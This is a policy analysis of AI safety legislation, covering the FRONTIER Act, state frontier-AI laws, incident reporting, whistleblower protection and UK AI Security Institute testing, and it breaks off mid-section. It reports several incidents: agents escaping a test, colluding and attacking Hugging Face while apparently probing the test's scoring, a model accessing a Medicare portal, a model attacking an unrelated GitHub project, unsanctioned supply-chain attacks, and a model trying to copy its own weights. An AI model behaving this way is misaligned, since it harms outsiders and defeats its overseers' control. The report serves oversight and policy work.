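The bill's rule against false statements is weaker than the state rules. It forbids a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or giving a false impression in a transparency report. The states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. They also forbid large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. All these rules excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. The bill would leave false claims in press releases to the Federal Trade Commission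 or other laws.

### Who decides what is in the framework?

The three state laws and the bill all require a large developer to comply with its own framework, which gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. Like the FTC's power over deceptive claims, this requirement also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a breach of a vague commitment is hard to prove. For example, it is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to have outsiders attack every model for four weeks than a promise to do "appropriate testing."

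A developer can also weaken its framework without any official's approval. SB 53 requires only that it publish the modified version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development, and it made that change easier to see but did not prevent it.

xAI is the usual example of a company doing the minimum. Bullock wrote in July that it complied with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework, which described its precautions in cursory and general terms, while its competitors' frameworks were typically much more informative. He saw no realistic way for California to demand more. This is one lawyer's judgement and not a systematic score, and xAI can revise its document whenever it likes. But the legal point holds for any company. A framework that addresses weight security with the sentence "We restrict access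 using industry-standard controls" has described an approach to the subject. It hasn't told a reader how many people can copy the weights or whether anyone would notice if they did.

New York's law goes further by requiring detail and letting the Department of Financial Services write rules. For practical and constitutional reasons, Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

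Section 3 of the FRONTIER Act would require the new Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, review them every year and update them where necessary. If the Under Secretary issued the rules on time, developers would have about six months to write frameworks that met them. A rule could require each developer to state its thresholds in measurable terms, name the official who can block a release, and explain what happens if a test is inconclusive. xAI, like other developers, would then have to provide this information or face a penalty.

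The bill is unclear about how far such rules could reach. On a narrow reading, the Under Secretary could specify only what information a framework must contain, because section 4 calls for "information relating to how" the developer does each thing listed. On a broader reading, the Under Secretary could also set minimum precautions, because the bill defines a framework as the protocols themselves. A developer facing an expensive rule would argue for the narrow reading, and Bullock notes that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that interpret their rulemaking powers broadly. Congress should settle the question in the bill's text, because otherwise the courts will probably have to decide it after the rules come out.

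Transparency reports get less attention. According to Bullock, the June discussion draft let Commerce regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of both documents. The July bill gives the Under Secretary an optional power over "approaches, formats, and procedures" for transparency reports but does not mention quality. A developer could face strict rules on how it plans to test a model and looser ones on how fully it reports the results.

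There are good reasons to leave developers some discretion. They know their models best, and outsiders can see which methods work when companies use different frameworks. A rule written in six months may lock in tests that are out of date within a year, and companies may treat the minimum as all they need to do. A rule's quality also depends on the officials who write it, and Bullock points out that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

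These points favour a fairly short list of minimum requirements, updated annually, rather than no list. Without a list, the company that discloses least sets the minimum for the industry, and its more open competitors take on legal risk by being specific.

### What may a developer keep secret?

Developers have some real secrets to protect. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to disclose information about their training data, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The case is now on appeal. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that joined a brief defending the law, thinks the outcome could influence what other states and Congress require of AI companies.

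Requiring developers to publish safety documents is easier to defend against the complaint that disclosure exposes trade secrets than requiring them to publish a list of training data. A developer can reveal that a model failed a hacking test without revealing how it built the model, and all three state laws allow it to redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the removed text for five years.

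A more serious worry is that a published framework could help attackers, for example by listing every question the developer's filters block or the systems that hold the model's weights. The FRONTIER Act therefore also lets a developer redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms", but that phrase is far too broad. A framework consists largely of such mechanisms, so a developer could cite the statute to redact most of the document.

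The bill provides one check that the states lack by requiring the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. But the public would depend on officials to object to excessive redactions, and section 4 gives them no express power to restore a passage. A narrower exception would cover only details that would materially help someone defeat a safeguard. The public could still read that a developer filters questions about pathogens and how often testers got past the filter, but not which phrasing they used to do it.

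### Should the law require a stated level of weight security?

The case for requiring more than disclosure is strongest for weight security, because nobody can recall a stolen model. Neither the bill nor the state laws set a minimum level of security. They require a large developer to describe how it protects unpublished weights and to follow that description. A developer would satisfy that part of SB 53 even if it let any of its engineers copy the weights to a laptop, as long as it disclosed this.

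A law could define the required level of security by the attacker that the defences have to stop. Ordinary good practice may keep out an amateur. Stopping an organised criminal group takes constant monitoring and tight control of passwords and equipment. Stopping a foreign intelligence service takes isolated systems, very few people with access, and checks on those people, because the service may have years to prepare and a recruit on the developer's staff. Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed a five-level scale along these lines in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They also recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and running programmes to catch insider threats.

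Disclosure works especially badly for protecting model weights. Customers can notice when a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but they can't inspect a data centre, and a company can't safely publish enough detail about its security to reassure them. Much of the damage from a theft would also fall on others, so developers have less incentive to pay for strong defences. Weight protection was the weakest area in Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 commitments.

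The main objection is that strict security would slow research and waste money. Defences against a determined state would hinder engineers, who work with the weights every day, and it is uncertain whether any company could meet such a standard soon. Requiring the same high level of security for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would also waste money on models that turn out to be harmless. The requirement would make little sense for a developer that plans to publish its weights anyway, except while it is still testing whether publication is safe.

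A graduated rule would avoid most of this. Every frontier developer would have to be able to stop ordinary criminals and careless or dishonest employees. The required level of security would rise when tests showed that a model could give serious help with weapons or hacking. Developers would have to prepare for the higher level before training ended, because a thief can take an unfinished model. They would give the evidence to the regulator in confidence and publish only the level they had reached.

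A model might also steal its own weights, since one in a laboratory study has already tried to copy them. The FRONTIER Act refers to "unauthorized modification or transfer" without specifying who does it, so its wording arguably covers this case. The state laws refer to "internal or external parties", which less clearly includes a model. But the federal wording only determines what a developer must describe. To require actual protection, Congress would have to instruct the Under Secretary to set minimum security levels, rather than rely on a generous reading of section 3 for that power.

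## What should developers have to report to the government, and how fast?

No federal AI law requires developers to tell the government if someone steals a copy of a frontier model's weights. California requires reports of some accidents and attacks, New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and the EU has its own incident-reporting requirement. Several bills in Congress would create a national requirement, and the Super Intelligence Force is also considering mandatory reporting. Drafters have to decide which events developers must report, when the reporting period begins, and who reads the reports.

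### Which events count?

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to report "critical safety incidents". The FRONTIER Act's list closely follows the one in California's SB 53, with two important differences:

| Event | FRONTIER Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies model weights without authorization | Reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
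| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit deception | The same |

The difference matters most for stolen weights. If a foreign spy copied a model and nobody was hurt, California would not require the developer to report the theft, even though the time to act is before anyone uses the copy. The federal bill would. In New York and Illinois, the most visible change to incident reporting is a shorter deadline.

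*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. The fourth is unclear in some cases. Suppose a model carries out an attack that could have killed hundreds of people but kills three. The developer should probably report it, because the risk was catastrophic and harm resulted, but a lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk "materializes" only when the harm passes the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

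A bigger problem is that the bill does not define "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and almost nothing that has happened so far would count. A loose definition might require a developer to report every agent that opened a file it was told to leave alone. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, so one company could have to file dozens of reports a year or none, depending on the definition. Congress could borrow the definition of a "control incident" from the October guidance by NIST, the NSA and CISA.

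Representative Trahan's revision would add to the list near misses, incidents involving critical infrastructure, and incidents that the developer should have known about. The full text had still not been released on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Near misses are worth collecting because they show a weakness before it hurts anyone. But the wording will need care, because a frontier developer runs huge numbers of tests in which models try things they shouldn't, and a regulator that received reports of them all would struggle to find the few that matter.

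### Dangerous abilities as well as events

A developer might discover in testing that its new model can design a dangerous pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, this discovery is not a critical safety incident, because nothing has happened yet. The government might first learn of it from the transparency report when the developer releases the model or, if the developer is large, from its periodic summary of the risks of internal use.

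Representative Moran, one of the two sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, would require a report at the time of discovery. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act*, dates from the 2026 session and is not law. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists what developers would have to report to the Commerce Department:

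- attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
- theft of model weights or unauthorized access to them;
- abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI without human help;
- other risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to fall under the bill, after consulting developers, researchers and security officials. This avoids the weaknesses of a compute threshold, but no developer would have a duty to report until the department had decided. Current models already find and exploit software flaws, so under the list a developer could have something to report about nearly every new release. It would be more useful to require a report only when a model does something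 its predecessors could not.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* goes further, describing a reporting hub that would cover confirmed harms and situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous capabilities. It treats CVE, a government-supported public list of known software flaws, as a starting point for a system that would study incidents and develop a shared vocabulary for them. CVE offers no analysis of incidents, and a related federal database scores flaws only by traditional cybersecurity measures. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review every report from a developer, but it doesn't require anyone to look for patterns across reports or warn other developers.

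### Fifteen days or three?

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The June discussion draft in the House used the same periods. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. Moran's bill allows seven days, and Commerce would then have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases.

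The starting point of a reporting deadline matters as much as its length. Under section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it could not wait for its investigators to finish. Three days is enough time to prepare the report, which has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later, which mostly answers the usual complaint about short deadlines, that early reports are often wrong. Moran's bill similarly provides for an initial report followed by supplements.

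For imminent danger to life, the FRONTIER Act requires the developer to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The 72-hour duty to report to the Under Secretary applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent danger, so a developer could read the bill as requiring a report to law enforcement instead of one to the Under Secretary. The federal AI regulator might then not learn about the most serious incidents. Congress presumably wants both law enforcement and the regulator to know, and could make that clear by adding one sentence.

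A short deadline also doesn't help if a developer isn't looking for incidents. A company with poor monitoring may never learn the facts that trigger the deadline, while a careful competitor files many reports. To address this problem, Trahan adds incidents that the developer should have known about. A case from the summer of 2026 shows how large the problem can be.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

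Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into its systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

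If the FRONTIER Act had been in force with a working reporting channel, and the agents had run on a frontier model, the first trigger would not have applied, because OpenAI's weights stayed where they were. On any ordinary reading, the second would not have applied either, because the harm was far from catastrophic. Baker Botts noted in November that none of the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Whether the deception trigger would have applied is arguable. The exception for tests probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But the government would have had to show that the agents deceived the company and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

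The remaining trigger is loss of control, and most people would say that hundreds of agents leaving a test and attacking another company fits that description. OpenAI could argue that it contained the agents once it knew about them. I expect a regulator would reject that argument, but the bill's text does not rule it out. If the trigger applied, OpenAI would have had to report to the Under Secretary by 23 July, three days after it identified its agents. State attorneys general who had asked for such reports would also have received the report.

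Because nobody was injured, California's definition would probably have covered the intrusion only if the deception trigger applied. Moran's bill would fit the intrusion best, since the agents evaded oversight.

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report to officials and, where lives are at risk, to the police. The victim of an AI intrusion often needs the information first, because it has to fix the vulnerability and find out what the intruder took. Requiring developers to notify affected companies would add little burden, and the omission is surprising because the bill was introduced in the same week that OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

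Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, responded to the intrusion by proposing to add language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside the environment its developer has set. He was also pressing for a committee session in September to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment rules might have prevented the attack, whereas with reporting rules the government could only have learned of it sooner.

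### The Medicare portal

The second case drew less attention but is a better test of a reporting deadline. On 18 June, an OpenAI system accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

The table shows when each rule would have required a report on the two cases, assuming that each incident met the definition and that American law applied. The range for Medicare covers discovery dates from 1 to 31 August.

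| Rule | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, New York, Illinois | 72 hours | 23 July | 4 August to 3 September |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | 27 July | 8 August to 7 September |
| California, June House draft | 15 days | 4 August | 16 August to 15 September |

OpenAI's notice of 10 September would have been too late under the 72-hour and seven-day rules, no matter which day in August OpenAI made the discovery. It would have met the 15-day rule only if the discovery was on or after 26 August.

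It is less certain that the incident would have been reportable at all. Accessing a government portal does not involve stolen weights, and nothing suggests catastrophic harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, reportability would again depend on "loss of control". That trigger arguably applies if the system went somewhere its operator had not allowed. If the system was carrying out a user's instructions, the incident looks more like misuse, which the bill's list covers only when the harm comes from a catastrophic risk. California's version would require a death, an injury or serious deception. Trahan's addition of critical infrastructure might cover a health insurance portal, though the final text would have to specify whether foreign infrastructure counts.

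The longest delay came before any of these deadlines would have started to run. OpenAI was unaware of what had happened for at least 44 of the 84 days between the access and the notice. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to three would have saved at most 12 days. A duty to keep logs and check them for unauthorized access would probably have saved more, and a "should have known" standard would give developers a reason to do so. That standard can be unfair if a regulator applies it with hindsight, so it should depend on what reasonable monitoring would have found at the time.

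The FRONTIER Act would not have required anyone to notify Australia either. An American developer's agents can reach systems in any country, and a foreign government would have to rely on the company or on officials in Washington to inform it.

### Why does internal use need its own duty?

Customers, journalists and outside researchers find many of the faults in a released model. None of them can see a model that only the developer's staff use, and the FRONTIER Act requires no transparency report until the developer releases it. Yet that model may be the company's most capable, and engineers may give it access to source code, computing clusters and the systems that monitor other models. Its faults can also spread to later models, because developers use their current models to help build the next ones.

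Incident reports cover internal use, but only after something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act therefore adds a second duty, which California also imposes. At least every three months, a large developer would send the Under Secretary a summary of its assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. The Under Secretary could learn, for instance, that a developer had begun letting agents run experiments overnight without supervision, long before the public heard of the model behind them.

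This has two weaknesses. The developer can propose "another reasonable schedule", and if the Under Secretary agrees, nothing in the bill stops the interval from growing to a year. The duty also applies only to large developers, so the $50 million revenue test would exempt many companies that don't release their models. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions SSI, an AI company that was reportedly worth $32 billion and had a website of about 320 words. If SSI trained a frontier model but earned less than $50 million, it would have to report a loss of control but not to send quarterly summaries. Dropping the revenue test for this duty alone would fix that without burdening small companies, because the test of $1 billion in AI spending would remain.

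### Who sees the reports?

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and another cosponsor, said when the bill came out that an advanced AI system had just escaped its developer's testing environment. She called it an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in the press release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Yet her bill could still keep most of the details of such an incident from the public. Developers would report in confidence, and the Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff who need the information. Congress and the president would get anonymized, aggregated figures once a year, starting by 1 January 2028. For example, the public might learn that there were 14 losses of control in 2027 but not which companies had them.

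Some secrecy is justified. A report may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired, and companies will be more candid if they don't expect their reports to become public. But the bill protects reports inconsistently. It expressly exempts assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, but not incident reports. To withhold those, officials would have to rely on the Act's general exceptions for things like trade secrets. The bill also allows every state attorney general to receive incident reports, and those officials can sue the developers that file them. A company deciding whether an ambiguous event is a "loss of control" will consider the risk of a lawsuit.

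As a compromise, the government could keep the details confidential for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and then publish a short account of each serious incident that names the developer. Congress could also bar regulators from penalizing a developer based solely on a prompt and honest report, but let them act on the underlying conduct if they prove it with other evidence.

### Whistleblowers

Any reporting rule depends on the company admitting that something went wrong. If it doesn't, employees are the main check, but those who speak up risk losing their jobs and, at a start-up, shares worth far more than their salaries.

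The June draft would have made the leading state protections against retaliation a national standard, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act dropped them in July. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, slightly overstates the problem when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. Employees could report a critical safety incident in confidence, because the bill lets any "member of the public" do so. But the Under Secretary need not read such a report, the channel isn't meant for other violations, such as a skipped audit, and nothing stops the company from firing an employee who uses it.

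If Congress restores the protections, it will have to decide what an employee may safely report. The narrow option, which is familiar from other industries and fairly easy for courts to apply, protects only employees who report a breach of the law. In AI this leaves out a lot, because little of what worries employees is illegal. For example, an engineer who sees managers switch off the monitoring on a powerful internal model to save money has no violation to report if no statute requires monitoring and the company never promised it.

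The broader option also protects reports of serious dangers that break no law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending bill that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025, takes this approach. It would protect reports of violations of federal law, failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. California's SB 53 also protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only when the danger stems from a catastrophic risk and the employee's job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the example might well not have such a job.

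If an OpenAI employee in the United States had learned of the access in the Medicare case in August and wanted to tell the government while the company was still deciding what to do, a rule limited to breaches of law might not have protected the employee at all, because no federal AI law required a report. Under the FRONTIER Act, failing to report the incident would have become a violation after 72 hours, if the incident qualified. A rule that covers dangers that break no law would have protected the employee from the first day, if the danger was serious enough.

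Developers can fairly object that AI researchers disagree about what is dangerous, and that a broad rule could shelter someone who leaks trade secrets over a policy dispute. The words "substantial and specific" exclude general unease about the technology. Congress could limit the risk further by protecting disclosures to the government and to the company's own managers, but not to the press or a competitor. Anthropic seems to accept some protection, since its draft bill includes it, according to Baker Botts. A proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would add an anonymous reporting channel at the Department of Homeland Security for developers and their employees, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Anonymity helps, but when only a few people know about an incident, their employer can often guess who reported it.

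The FRONTIER Act would probably leave California's ban on retaliating against employees in place, because the ban does not obviously belong to any of the subjects the Act would take over from the states. Employees in states without such a law would have only whatever protection ordinary employment law gives them.

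## What has the United Kingdom learned by testing models without a law?

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested frontier models before release since about the beginning of 2024. It does this by agreement with developers. No British law lets it demand access to a model, and it cannot block a release. AISI also publishes detailed results for American models, while CAISI has mostly kept its own results private. AISI's record is therefore good evidence of how much a government can learn when companies are free to refuse testing.

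### An institute with money but no powers

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government launched the institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to the AI Security Institute's *Apply to join AISI* page. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and added a team on criminal misuse. Mark Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the technology department wanted the new name to reflect serious risks with security implications. Critics at the time saw signs that the government was losing interest in safety.

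The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading developers. The institute also has priority access to the government's supercomputers. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

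The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The move brings the testers closer to the prime minister, but it could drive away the scarce specialists the institute depends on. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations.

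### What does a test involve?

Under its voluntary agreements, the institute gets access to a model before the developer deploys it. Its staff measure capability by setting the model tasks such as breaking into a practice network, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off. They test the safeguards by trying to get past the filters as a criminal would. They also watch for conduct that nobody asked for, such as sabotage of safety research. For some companies, they also attack the systems that monitor what AI agents do inside the company, which outsiders rarely get to examine.

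No law guarantees the testers a minimum amount of time, so how long they have depends on the developer. Test results also depend on how much computing the model can use. AISI measures this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and a higher token limit lets the model work on a task for longer. In the institute's network simulations, performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, the most that the testers allowed. A test with too little time or too few tokens can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is.

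The institute shares its findings with the developer, but no statute obliges the company to fix a flaw, delay a release or reply. Ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on defending their computers, also use the results. The public gets blog posts and papers about some of the models.

### The 2026 hacking results

The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates this would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

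The testers also used shorter puzzles in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of those.

A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

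With only ten attempts, two equally capable models would fairly often produce a gap as wide as 3 against 6 by luck, so that comparison alone does not show that the newer version was better. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence because the earlier version had failed to complete it.

Both simulations are easier to attack than most real targets. The testers give the model a foothold inside the network, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could defeat good defences, and is now building simulations that include them.

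A test before release can also underestimate a model if evaluators use an early checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Anthropic's partners received a version much stronger than an early internal one that some evaluators had used. If the institute tested that early version in April, as its later post suggests, its first published figures understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic was distributing. A testing law would need to require access to the version a developer intends to release, and another test if the developer substantially improves it.

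AISI also tracks how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. It estimates how long each of its practice tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. The estimate is rough for the longest tasks because only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

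Ministers used this work within days of the Mythos announcement. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* cited the tests as a warning, but it claimed that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. The institute had measured only performance on its own set of hacking tasks.

The institute also concluded that hacking ability increasingly arises as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If that is right, leaving hacking out of a model's training is not enough to prevent it from becoming good at hacking. This is a reason to test every frontier model, including those whose developers have no interest in cybersecurity.

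In September the institute tested how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaves when it has a chance to exceed its instructions. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Blog*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. A test of ability alone would have missed this behavior, because it measures only what a model can do when told to.

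### An accident in the institute's own tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of one of the institute's own hacking tests. After failing to get what it needed from a simulated network, it tried to attack a real software project run by someone with no connection to the test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attack failed. The institute's investigators found that the model often acknowledged the possible harm and carried on anyway. When Anthropic reran the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack far more often than three other models did.

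The institute disclosed the incident and published an investigation on 23 October. It has also tightened the security of its tests, though it said on 1 October that work remained. Its openness is creditable, but the accident shows that a government tester can endanger outsiders just as a developer can. The FRONTIER Act puts its reporting duty on developers, not on the public bodies that test their models. If American testing expands, those bodies will need containment rules and their own duty to report.

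### What has the arrangement achieved?

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute "highly effective", citing the technology department's annual report, which credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Finding them early is useful because a developer can repair a safeguard far more easily before millions of people use the model. But the department was counting its own agency's successes, and the count doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many the developers fixed. People outside the companies also can't tell which flaws the companies' own testers would have caught.

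The benefits of the institute's published research are easier to see. The network simulations gave governments an independent measure of Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced it. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, which is used by other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies.

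The institute has also persuaded technical experts to work in government for less than they could earn at a developer. When a company withholds a model, these experts can still test open-weight ones. In 2026 they found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Hospitals and banks can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a dangerous capability.

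### When developers withheld their models

On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of very few organisations to have examined Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute lost that position less than three months later.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute access, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the company had let similar American organisations test the model. OpenAI had let the institute test Astra the week before.

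The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. This suggests that Britain was not singled out, but British officials still could not examine the model.

Later that month the problem spread to OpenAI. The White House had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The account comes from unnamed sources quoted by Politico, and British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

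Cavanaugh and Camilleri calculate that access returned after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

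Voluntary testing can therefore fail even when a developer is willing to cooperate, because its own government may object. A British statute would only partly solve this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might delay its British launch in response, and the law would have little effect on a model the company used only inside the United States. Congress is better placed to require testing, since most leading developers are American.

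Parliament has had trouble getting access to the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that its July request for a meeting with the institute had not been confirmed after almost two months. Parliamentary scrutiny matters more than usual here because the public has no right, under the agreements or any statute, to see every result.

### Where British legislation stands

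Labour won the 2024 election with a promise to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed a law. In published evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness complained that ministers had delayed consultation on the promised bill. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with existing systems.

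Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach works for a bank's lending software, but no lender or hospital can check whether a model helps people make weapons. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none devoted to it.

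In its inquiry *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee asked what regulation AI might require. On 14 September 2026 it called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee can recommend a law but cannot make the government introduce one. In mid-November the institute still had no power to compel access.

The government has chosen a smaller step for now. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), issued on 12 October, promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes could address loss of control and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Narayan said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", but they have yet to settle the details with Parliament and the organisations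 that would have to comply.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* notes that much will depend on which organisations have to report and on what counts as "frontier". If only hospitals and power companies have to report, they could report an attack by an AI agent after it reached them, but the developer that lost control of the agent would have no new duty to warn anyone.

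## Should the United States require government testing before release?

British testers lost access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn because no law entitled them to it. Congress could give an American agency a legal right to this access. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the main proposal, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release.

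On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order that set up voluntary access, Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth", according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He accepted that responsible developers will cooperate, as Anthropic did after announcing Mythos, but did not trust every developer to do so. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes an earlier Senate bill, from December 2024 and now defunct, that would have created a federal review office and banned the deployment of risky models.

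### The American AI Security Act, step by step

As MeriTalk describes the bill, the review would run as follows:

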